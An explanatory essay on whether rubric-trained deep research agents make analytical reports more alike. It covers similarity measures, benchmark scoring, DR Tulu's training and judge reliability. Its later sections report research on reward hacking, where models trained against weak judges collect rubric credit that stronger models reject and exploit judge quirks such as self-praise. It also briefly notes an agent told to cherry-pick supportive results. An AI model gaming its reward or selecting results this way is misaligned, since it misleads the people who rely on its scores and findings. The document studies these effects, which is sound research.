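# Do AI research agents trained on similar quality criteria make analytical writing more alike?

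## The question, its terms and how sameness is measured

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web, reads the pages it finds and writes a long report with citations. Several companies sell such systems, often under the name "deep research". In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 150,000 questions that users had put to one of these systems and found that 37.3% concerned science and technology and 17.2% economics and business. Developers train or grade many of these agents on lists of quality criteria, and the lists resemble one another. This raises the question of whether wide use of the agents leads to homogenization. Homogenization here means that texts by different authors or systems on the same question differ less from one another than they do in a stated baseline.

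Suppose a hundred analysts in different cities must each advise on whether to charge drivers for entering the city centre. Twenty considerations bear on the question, and an analyst working alone finds four of them. If the analysts find their four more or less at random, the hundred reports together will almost certainly contain all twenty. Now suppose every analyst uses a research agent, and each report covers eight considerations. Each report is better, but if the agents keep returning the same eight, the hundred reports together contain only those eight, and nobody reading a single report could notice the loss. Real analysts do not search at random, because they share textbooks and newspapers, so the variety of their reports without agents also has to be measured.

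A closely related experiment gave a more encouraging result. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) examined whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already answered from the same data. They ran two coding agents on it twenty times each, using an identical prompt. OpenAI's Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams had, and Anthropic's Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. On most outcomes, both agents' estimates were close to the human teams' estimates. The experiment shows that agents given the same question can use different methods, but it doesn't directly apply to agents that write research reports from the web, because these agents started from a supplied data set.

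### How a research agent works and how developers train it

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce a research agent's work to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets, and a fetch returns the text of one page. The agent's language model chooses an action, adds the result to its history and chooses again, until it stops and writes a report from the pages it has gathered. Commercial products may first ask the user to clarify the question. Agents that send similar queries to the same search engine will get similar lists back, so similarities between their reports can arise before any writing begins. One typical error, according to Yu and colleagues, is to rely heavily on sources that appear early or prominently and leave conflicting evidence unreconciled.

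The language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. All later training is called post-training, and *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes its three common stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example answers. In preference training, they use ranked answers to make the model more likely to produce the higher-ranked kind. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

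The reward for solving a sum can depend on whether the answer is right. A report on congestion charging has no answer key, so developers write a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and have a second language model, the judge model, score the report against it. OpenAI's *deep research* system card, the safety document for the company's agent, describes training tasks that ranged from ones with a known answer to open-ended ones with rubrics, and a reasoning model that did the grading.

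### What can grow alike

Reports can become more alike in their wording, sources, framing or conclusions without becoming more alike in the other three. Framing here means the choice of what a question is about. One report may treat the congestion charge as a matter of traffic flow, another of air quality, and a third of fairness to people who live where no bus runs. A hundred reports could use the same framing and still make opposite recommendations, or make the same recommendation based on entirely different sources.

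There is good evidence that these levels can vary independently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 language models on 25 textual measures and concluded that the models "say similar things in different words". In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that variety of wording and variety of meaning moved in opposite directions within one model. On a story-writing task, a version of the open model Olmo 3 went from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure of lexical variety during post-training, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Conclusions can also shift without a matching change in the spread of estimates. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs declaring it supported rose from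 10% to 90%, but the spread of estimates hardly changed. A study that measures only wording, or only conclusions, will therefore miss much of what happens at the other levels.

### Three simple measures

The most common measure of sameness rests on embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts close in meaning get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other. Embedding distance is 1 minus that similarity. For a set of *n* reports with vectors $z_1, \ldots, z_n$, one averages over all pairs:

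$$\text{average similarity} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(z_i, z_j)$$

Three reports whose pairs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have an average similarity of 0.8 and an average distance of 0.2.

Embedding similarity takes little compute, but it mostly measures shared topic. Qiu and colleagues asked people to rate 90 pairs of model answers and found that embedding similarity correlated only moderately (0.417) with ratings of similarity in meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence correlated more strongly (0.606). One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, though the raters gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

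For lists, such as the sources two reports cite, the usual measure of sameness is Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items in both lists divided by the number of distinct items in either. If two reports cite ten sources each and have four in common, they cite sixteen distinct sources between them, so the overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) applied this measure to ten reports that Google's research agent produced from the same question about cybersecurity. The typical report cited 79 pages. The median overlap between two source lists was just over 0.01, roughly equivalent to two lists of 79 pages with two in common. The median overlap was 0.12 for the organisations, products, techniques and other named items that the reports mentioned.

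This looks like a lot of variety from a single agent. However, Pykälä and Kaski compared exact web addresses, and two addresses may lead to pages that support the same claim, or even to the same document. They also tested only one agent on one question. The result is evidence against identical bibliographies, but it doesn't show whether the ten reports differed in content.

The effective number of distinct answers comes from ecology, where it measures the diversity of species. *Hill–Shannon diversity* is the technical name, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) explains it as the effective number of distinct, equally common elements in a population. If a share $p_i$ of the reports gives answer *i*, then

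$$\text{effective number} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Let a hundred reports contain four recommendations. If each appears 25 times, the effective number is 4. If one appears 85 times and the others five times each, it is about 1.8, although a plain count would still give four. (Counts of unique arguments, which serve for public debates, are a relative of this measure.)

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) applied the effective number to factual claims. They split model answers into single claims, grouped claims that imply one another, and computed the number from the group sizes. They also trimmed their samples to cover each system's range of claims equally well, because a system with many rare claims needs more sampling to reveal its variety.

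The effective number should be reported with the share of the most common answer, because it can mislead on its own. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and found an effective number of 6.23, even though 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Some responses listed several metaphors, which added rare answers and raised the effective number. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, it was 1.86.

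### Compared with what?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) distinguish repetition within one model from similarity between models. They put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. When a single model answered the same request fifty times, the average similarity between its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. By comparison, randomly paired responses scored 0.1 to 0.2.

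Schaeffer and colleagues objected that answers to unrelated requests are far too easy a baseline, since any two people who answer the same question in the same language will also score above it. They instead looked at pairs of model answers that responded to one prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8. Ordinary same-prompt pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained after the correction. Jiang and colleagues now describe their random pairs as a reference for the scale only.

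Human answers to the same questions make an even better baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 models with human answers to 390 prompts in 13 languages, with about three volunteers per prompt. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two different people. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque. The volunteers were writing short chat replies, so the comparison is only suggestive for analytical reports. Good human baselines are also becoming hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues dropped a small pilot with paid respondents because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

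| What the two texts share | Similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: answers to unrelated prompts | about 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| The prompt, with two human authors | 0.657 | Davey and colleagues |
| The prompt, with different ideas from models | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| The prompt, with two different models | 0.750 | Davey and colleagues |
| The prompt, with two different models | 0.71–0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
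| The prompt and the model | 0.857 | Davey and colleagues |

All six figures come from the same embedding model, but the prompts differ between studies, so strict comparison is possible only within a study. Even so, the table allows a rough calculation of how much the baseline matters. Qiu and colleagues use a normalised score for similarity between models:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{within}}}$$

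Here *D* is the average distance for random pairs, for different models, or for one model asked repeatedly. A score of 1 means that switching models adds no more variety than asking one model again. Their own distances (0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, in that order) give a score of 0.91. The distances of Davey and colleagues give about 0.86 when unrelated answers are used as the random pairs, and 0.47 when pairs of human authors are used instead.

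Model output can also be compared with web search results or with earlier model output, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. Wright and colleagues tested 27 models on 155 topics and found that every system was less diverse in its claims than the top 40 Google results, but that diversity had risen substantially over three years. Qiu and colleagues report that between 2024 and 2026 the embedding distance between models fell by 10.0% while the sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%.

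For knowledge work, the variety that ultimately matters is the variety across all writers, and neither kind of model comparison is enough to determine it. Suppose that analysts working without agents are spread evenly over ten recommendations, and that they then divide evenly among four agents, each of which always gives the same recommendation, different from the other three. Although no two agents agree, the effective number of recommendations falls from ten to four. If the analysts had started with three recommendations, the same agents would have raised the number to four.

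### When agreement is no loss

Some narrowing only removes errors. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks by which differences between answers matter. All models should agree when asked for the largest Spanish-speaking country. For a mathematical problem, the answer should be the same, though the method may vary. Different factual perspectives are useful for a historical inquiry, and different views are useful for advice.

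Karouzos and colleagues measured variety a second time among correct answers only, to separate narrowing among correct answers from the loss of wrong ones. On a test of following checkable instructions, narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83.4% of the lost variety. On short programming problems it accounted for 38%, and the rest came from the loss of wrong answers. Some human variety also comes from mistakes, so a human baseline is a point of comparison, not a target.

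The congestion charge raises both kinds of question. Whether traffic fell in a city that introduced one has a true answer, and nothing is lost if a hundred reports converge on it. (Formal arguments that disagreement can help inquirers reach such an answer are a separate matter.) Whether to introduce a charge also depends on how one weighs revenue, health and fairness, so it is a loss if a defensible position disappears.

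### The chain from criteria to knowledge work

The worry about research agents amounts to five claims:

1. Developers train and grade their agents on similar criteria.
2. Training on such criteria narrows what an agent writes.
3. Agents from different makers converge on the same output.
4. People adopt that output in their own work.
5. The resulting texts return as sources for agents and as training data for models.

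No study has yet followed this chain from end to end, and the claims do not stand or fall together.

Developers clearly use rubrics. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) names several systems and methods that do, including OpenAI's agent and the open model DR Tulu. It also describes agents whose developers emphasise synthetic tasks or verification. Developers who use rubrics may not use the same ones, although general criteria like those of Fan and colleagues (comprehensiveness, coherence, clarity, insightfulness) would fit almost any report.

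Post-training is associated with less varied output. In the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, the effective number of different answers, computed from embeddings, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. But the reward may not be the main cause. Fortier and colleagues found strong convergence right after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training or reinforcement learning, and produced similar convergence in base models by prompting alone. If they are right, agents from different makers could converge because their base models learned from similar text, and changing the rubric would do little to prevent it.

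Adoption depends on whether people copy an agent's framing or argue with it, and comparing model outputs cannot show which they do. Model-written text can also return as training data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* describes how even a collection of several models can eventually degenerate when they train on their collective output. How far this applies outside such a closed loop depends on how much human writing and new evidence continue to enter the training data.

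## DeepResearch Bench and DR Tulu: how reports are scored and agents trained on the scores

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 100 research tasks on which developers compare their agents, and RACE is the method that scores the reports. The benchmark's mix of topics is based on 44,019 research questions that people had put to a chatbot with web search. Experts wrote the tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. The benchmark only tests agents, but a developer who wants a high score has a reason to prefer whatever training raises it. The University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and several partners trained DR Tulu, an open research agent, using rubric scores directly as the reward.

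### How RACE scores a report

RACE assesses every report on the same four dimensions. Comprehensiveness is whether the report covers all the key areas, and insight is how deeply it analyses causes, effects and trends. Instruction-following is how closely it keeps to the task, and readability concerns its structure and language. A judge model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the original experiments, determines everything else in the score.

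The judge first sets a weight for each dimension based on the task, without seeing any report. RACE averages these weights over several attempts. The judge then writes a list of weighted criteria for each dimension. Du and colleagues' example is a task about remote work and commercial property. Under comprehensiveness, coverage of offices, shops and industrial buildings gets a weight of 0.20, differences between cities get 0.15, and wider social and economic effects get 0.10.

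Next, the judge reads the report side by side with a reference report on the same task, and gives each of them 0 to 10 points on every criterion. The references are reports that Google's research agent produced in April 2025. Du and colleagues added them because judges that scored reports one at a time tended to give them all high marks. Weighted averages of the points yield one overall score for the report and one for the reference, and the final score is

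$$S_{\text{final}} = \frac{S_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{target}} + S_{\text{ref}}}$$

which benchmark tables multiply by 100.

Take a report on the congestion charge, with weights of 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.35 for insight, 0.20 for instruction-following and 0.15 for readability. Suppose the report earns 8, 7, 9 and 8 points on the four dimensions and the reference earns 7, 7, 8 and 8. Then

$$S_{\text{target}} = 0.30 \cdot 8 + 0.35 \cdot 7 + 0.20 \cdot 9 + 0.15 \cdot 8 = 7.85$$

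$$S_{\text{ref}} = 0.30 \cdot 7 + 0.35 \cdot 7 + 0.20 \cdot 8 + 0.15 \cdot 8 = 7.35$$

and the final score is 7.85/15.20, or 51.6 on the usual scale.

### Does the reference reward resemblance?

If agents earned points for looking like one old report from Google, the benchmark would push them all towards it. The formula doesn't do this, because no term in it measures similarity. For a fixed reference score, the final score rises whenever the report's own score rises:

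$$\frac{\partial S_{\text{final}}}{\partial S_{\text{target}}} = \frac{S_{\text{ref}}}{(S_{\text{target}} + S_{\text{ref}})^2} > 0$$

The formula uses the reference only to set the scale, so an exact copy of the reference would earn the same points and score 50. To score above 50, a report must do better than the reference on criteria that the judge writes before seeing either report.

Published scores fit this reading. When Du and colleagues tested Google's agent against references from the same product, it scored 48.88, close to the 50 that the formula gives when a report and its reference receive equal marks. By September 2026, with the same references and GPT-5.5 as judge, *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* recorded 54.95 for ChatGPT's agent and 55.25 for LongCat's own. These scores are closer to the maximum than they look, because in the example above even a report with full marks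 on every criterion would score only 10/17.35, or 57.6. A report can score 55.25 on a single task only if the judge gives the reference 8.1 points or fewer.

The reference could still influence the result because the judge reads the two reports together. If a criterion requires coverage of the "key areas", the judge may take those to be the areas the reference covers. Du and colleagues separately tested RACE without the reference and with the two reports in reverse order, but they used both tests to measure agreement with human experts. A direct test of anchoring would keep the report fixed and swap the reference for an equally good one with a different framing.

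The criteria are a more obvious source of sameness. In the original set-up, models from one family wrote the criteria, applied them and produced the references, and every agent that attempts a task is scored on the same criteria. If the judge omits people without a bus service when it lists the key areas of a congestion charge, no agent earns comprehensiveness points for discussing them.

### What experts agree on

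To check RACE against human opinion, Du and colleagues had experts grade reports by four agents on the 50 Chinese tasks, with three experts per task. RACE agreed with the experts on which report was better in 71.3% of pairs, while the experts agreed among themselves in 68.4%. With a plain request for an overall score, agreement with the experts was only 58.9%. Removing task-specific parts of the method lowered agreement by only three percentage points at most, to 68.3% with one fixed list of criteria for all tasks and to 71.1% without any weights.

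General criteria did much worse on a harder test. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, took the two best candidate reports for each of 5,651 questions and asked at least three experts which they preferred. On held-out questions, scores based on general criteria written by people agreed with the experts' preference 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. Agreement rose to 60.8% with criteria that GPT-5 wrote for each question, and to 65.7% with criteria from a model trained on the experts' choices. General criteria can apparently distinguish a strong agent from a weak one, but they help little in choosing between two good reports.

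The experts in this second study agreed on 71.4% of comparisons. Agreement was highest on law and science and lowest on the arts and daily life. Some of the disagreement is surely carelessness, but some must reflect real differences in what readers want from a report, which a single score can't represent. Lv and colleagues settle each comparison by majority vote, so a report that one expert in three prefers counts as the loser, just like a report that nobody prefers. Training on such labels doesn't reward an agent for writing what the minority prefers.

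### How DR Tulu learns from rubrics

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 16,000 example runs, each with its reasoning, searches and final answer. GPT-5 produced nearly all of them, and about 1,000 came from Ai2 ScholarQA, a system that writes literature reviews.

GPT-5 had detailed instructions to use clear headers, few lists, and paragraphs of two to five sentences with clear topic sentences. It was also instructed to prefer authoritative sources, such as peer-reviewed papers, and recent work in fast-moving fields. The student model thus learned its searching and writing habits from a single teacher before it received any reward.

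The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions. For roughly 5,000 of them, a program searched for the question and passed the top ten results to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote an initial rubric from them. The remaining questions came with rubrics from an earlier data set. During training the agent answered each question eight times, using live search. GPT-4.1-mini, now as judge, marked each answer on each criterion with 0, 0.5 or 1. If criterion *k* has weight $w_k$ and answer *y* to question *x* receives mark $J_k$, the score is

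$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k J_k}{\sum_{k:\, w_k>0} w_k}$$

Criteria with negative weights describe faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word. For example, an answer that receives marks of 1, 0.5 and 1 on three criteria of weight 1, and 0.5 on a fault of weight −1, scores (2.5 − 0.5)/3, or 0.67. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the average of their group of eight. Smaller rewards for citations, searching and correct format supplement the rubric score.

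The rubric also changes during training. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the question, the eight answers, the searches used to produce them and the existing criteria, then proposes up to five new criteria that separate the better answers from the worse ones. After the judge has marked all the answers, a program discards every added criterion on which all eight received the same mark. It ranks the remaining added criteria by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps the top five. The initial criteria remain in use throughout.

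The results were strong for such a small model:

| System | DeepResearch Bench | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after fine-tuning | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI's agent | 46.9 | 64.9 |

The other three benchmarks cover health and scientific literature. On one of them, an answer from DR Tulu cost about 0.2 cents and an answer from OpenAI's agent about $1.80. (Within DR Tulu's training, the runs with the highest reward were not always the best on the benchmarks, which raises the problem of over-optimization.)

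The model gained 33.7 points on average, 22.0 from imitating the example runs and 11.7 from the rubric reward. This fits the finding of Fortier and colleagues that much of the convergence between models is already present after supervised fine-tuning. Score gains don't measure similarity, but if the agents of different developers are alike, a shared teacher model is at least as plausible a cause as a shared rubric.

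### Can a changing rubric make room for new content?

Suppose that one of DR Tulu's eight answers on the congestion charge reports that a charge elsewhere pushed traffic into a neighbouring town, an effect the initial rubric doesn't mention. A fixed rubric would give no credit for this finding, but with a changing rubric, GPT-4.1 can add a criterion for it, which gives that answer an advantage over the other seven. Shao and colleagues designed the method partly to credit relevant knowledge that the agent has found and the rubric lacks.

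Training then makes the successful answer more likely, so more of the next eight answers will mention the neighbouring town. When all eight mention it, their marks for that criterion no longer differ, and the program drops it. This makes room for another criterion, and the agent may later leave out the town without penalty unless GPT-4.1 proposes the criterion again. The criteria change over a long training run, but each step rewards the same additions in all eight answers.

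The ranking rule also disfavors criteria that few answers meet. If four of eight answers fully meet a criterion and the others don't meet it at all, the standard deviation of the marks is 0.50, compared with 0.33 if only one answer meets it. A criterion based on a finding in a single answer is therefore kept only if fewer than five other added criteria divide the answers more evenly. A framing that appears in none of the eight answers is unlikely to become a criterion, because GPT-4.1 writes criteria by contrasting those answers.

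We can't tell from benchmark scores how these effects balance out. Shao and colleagues found that the changing criteria raised scores by up to two points over the initial rubric alone, so they do help quality. But *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reached the same quality without them. It breaks a topic into a tree of sub-questions with supporting documents, turns the ends of the branches into criteria, and writes the training question last so that it matches the criteria. The resulting agent, also built on Qwen3-8B but trained with a fixed rubric, averaged 68.3 on three benchmarks. An intermediate version of DR Tulu averaged 68.2 after about thirteen times as much computation.

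The specificity of the criteria probably affects the similarity of reports more than whether the criteria change. Shao and colleagues distinguish criteria that name a fact ("The response should mention benchmarks A and B") from criteria that name only a topic ("The response should discuss benchmarks"). When a model wrote rubrics from memory, 22% of the criteria named a fact. The share was 56% when the model had search results, and 52% among the criteria added during training. Specific criteria make a better reward because they are harder to satisfy with vague or invented text, but they also determine more of what every high-scoring answer must contain.

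### The floor that a rubric sets on overlap

The effect of specific criteria can be put in numbers. Suppose two agents each write a report that makes 20 distinct points, and both reports satisfy a rubric that specifies 12 of them. Each report then has 8 points of its own choosing. Even if those 8 are completely different, the two reports together contain 12 + 8 + 8 = 28 distinct points and share 12 of them. Their Jaccard overlap is at least 12/28, or 0.43. In general, if reports of *n* points all satisfy *k* specified points,

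$$\text{overlap} \geq \frac{k}{2n-k}$$

This is a minimum, because the agents will usually share some of their free points too. If there are 52 reasonable points on the topic, 12 in the rubric and 40 others, two agents that each choose 20 at random would share about 7.7 on average, an overlap of about 0.24. If both must include the 12 rubric points and choose their other 8 at random from the remaining 40, they would share about 13.6 on average, an overlap of about 0.52.

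The minimum overlap is lower under weaker assumptions. With 40 points per report it is 12/68, or 0.18, so longer reports leave more room for differences. If the rubric specifies 15 points and each report covers 12 of them, the reports could miss different ones and share as few as 9 of 31 distinct points, or 0.29. Criteria that name only a topic may set no minimum, because two reports can both discuss fairness and make different points about it.

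DR Tulu has a rubric for each of its training questions, but nobody writes rubrics for the questions users ask later. Whatever general habits the rubrics taught carry over to those questions, but the arithmetic doesn't cover these habits. It applies directly to benchmarks, where every agent is scored against the same list on the same task. Agreement on established facts is no loss, so the floor becomes a problem when the list contains one framing of the question and leaves out the others.

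### Who writes the criteria and who applies them

If each developer used a different teacher, rubric writer and judge, their rewards might pull in different directions. The published designs are only partly independent:

| System | Source of example runs | Source of criteria | Judge | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | GPT-5, with some runs from Ai2 ScholarQA | GPT-4.1-mini at first, GPT-4.1 during training | GPT-4.1-mini | DeepResearch Bench and three others |
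| DEEPRUBRIC-8B | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, revised by GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | DeepResearch Bench and two others |
| Agent of Lv and colleagues | Starts from an existing agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch | Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on expert preferences | Qwen3-235B-A22B | DeepResearch Bench |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | A teacher model in LongCat's own workflow | Review articles and collections of sources | GPT-5.5 on DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench and three others |
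| OpenAI's agent | Not in the system card | Not in the system card | A reasoning model | DeepResearch Bench, by Du and colleagues |

DeepResearch Bench is the only element all five agents share. The two smallest also share a starting model, and both learned from runs by OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The rubric writers and judges vary more, but two experiments suggest that this variety may matter little. When Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3 instead of 59.6. When Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 instead of GPT-5.1 to revise the criteria, the score was 67.0 instead of 67.1. Either models from different companies reward much the same things, or the benchmarks can't detect the difference.

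Lv and colleagues got a contrasting result when they trained the same agent with several kinds of rubric and tested it on DeepResearch Bench. It scored 41.8 before this training, 42.9 with general criteria, 43.4 with criteria from GPT-5 and 49.3 with criteria from the model that had learned from human experts. The source of the criteria can therefore matter, at least when human judgments enter the reward. However, the gains were measured on the same benchmark that others use, so the experiment doesn't show that a different reward leads to a different kind of report.

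Outsiders can't make such comparisons for the most widely used agents. OpenAI's system card mentions reinforcement learning with rubrics and a grading model, but it doesn't include the rubrics, their weights or who wrote them. The benchmark and training papers in this comparison test Google's and Anthropic's agents from the outside, and none names a rubric, teacher or judge used to train them. The two companies may have published such details elsewhere, but here the claim that all the leading agents train on similar criteria rests on open systems and one short description from OpenAI.

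OpenAI's undisclosed choices may affect more than its own product. An open agent that imitates GPT-5's runs can pick up habits GPT-5 learned from OpenAI's training, even if the agent's developers write an entirely different rubric.

### How far the judges can be trusted

Every design in the table depends on a model's ability to judge long reports. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, tested 19 judges on 331 comparisons of two, three or four reports on the same task. They chose reports of fairly similar quality and similar length, so that a judge couldn't succeed by picking the longest. They took the correct answers from RACE and a second benchmark with expert-written rubrics, and annotators with PhD-level training then checked those answers.

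General language models did best. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 78.9% and two versions of Qwen3-235B averaged 77.8%. The best conventional reward model, which gives any text a single quality score, reached 63.8%. Judges were much better at comparing reports than at scoring them separately, by about 25 percentage points on pairs. When they scored reports one at a time, they gave most of them 80 or 85, which produced many ties. This supports RACE's practice of showing the judge two reports together. However, shuffling the order of the reports changed accuracy by up to 7 points.

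Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong judgments in detail. In 63.5% of them the judge had relied on considerations that weren't in the rubric, such as how recent the sources were or how many figures the report contained. The three judges under study made this kind of error at about the same rate. Other errors were more particular to one model. DeepSeek-V3 accounted for most cases of rewarding headings, diagrams and length, while Qwen3-235B accounted for most cases in which the judge lacked knowledge and took a true fact for an invention. Combining several judges could dilute these individual weaknesses, but it wouldn't remove an error that all of them make. (Whether judges also share a taste for common arguments is a separate question, which public debates can help to answer.)

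One of the 52 cases shows how a rubric can reward a particular conclusion. The task was to compare reinforcement learning with distillation (training on a larger model's output) as ways to improve small language models. The rubric assigned 6 of its 18 points to explanations of why distillation works better. According to the grading model, one report gave a balanced comparison but didn't explain why distillation was superior. It received none of those 6 points and scored 6 overall, while a report that argued for distillation scored 10. Without the rubric, all three judges preferred the balanced report, which Liu and colleagues count as an error.

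Whether it really was an error depends on the state of the science, which the rubric score doesn't show. If distillation is known to be better, the rubric rewards a correct answer. If the question is still open, the rubric rewards one side of it, and an agent trained on the rubric would learn to take that side.

The accuracy figures have a related weakness, because they largely measure agreement with RACE and similar rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top judge, belongs to the same model family as the judge that produced many of the labels. Liu and colleagues reply that neither of the two main grading models was among the 19 and that people checked every label. But those people agreed on only 63% of the rankings at first, and on about 85% after discussion. When the checkers still disagreed, Liu and colleagues removed the comparison, reasoning that each report might have its own merits. This excluded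 the comparisons that would show how a judge treats two good reports that differ in kind.

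## Two training experiments on what optimization adds and removes

DR Tulu's scores rose in both training stages, but scores don't show what changed in the answers. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, studied such changes by keeping the rubrics fixed, changing the judge and having other models inspect the results. A team at the University of Sheffield measured how much variety the open model Olmo 3 lost at each stage of post-training. Neither experiment involved research agents, but each isolates a step that agent developers also use.

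### The same rubrics under a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that already followed instructions, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. The model wrote 16 answers to each question without using search. A judge model marked each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted marks determined the reward.

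The main runs in each field differed only in the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. Mahmoud and colleagues checked both judges' marks against a panel of three stronger models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In a preliminary test, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

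Every 25 training steps, the researchers collected the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They then calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria in answers about a congestion charge, and all three panel models reject four of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because it doesn't count criteria that only two panel models reject.

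| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was not recognised by any panel model. This share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points in the larger versions, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

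The results were similar on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 by the end of the run.

Mahmoud and colleagues also classified 53,447 cases of wrongly credited criteria. In 33% of them, the judge accepted an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. In another 21%, the answer merely touched on the right topic. The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. Two developers who use different judges may therefore still teach their agents the same shortcuts, which could make the agents' writing more alike. However, both training judges are OpenAI models, so the similarity may not extend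 to judges from other companies.

Models can also learn a judge's arbitrary preferences. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge preferences for features such as particular words or self-praise, and the trained model exploited the preference in six of eight settings.

### Better with the rubric, worse without it

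Even a judge that makes no mistakes can only score answers on the criteria in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared how the original medical model and the version trained with the strong judge answered 500 questions. The panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

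The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the two models differed:

| Quality | Original model | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The main changes went in the same direction for all three panel models. The loss was smaller in science, where one panel model's overall rating fell by 0.31 points with the strong judge and by 1.65 with the weak one.

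Even when it judged without the rubric, the panel had a prompt that listed the qualities in the table, with instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from different instructions, since the rubric rewards coverage and the prompt penalises padding. No human readers took part in this comparison, and some might agree with the rubric. For example, a doctor who wants to see every possible diagnosis may accept a long answer that a patient would find useless.

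### What the model learned to add

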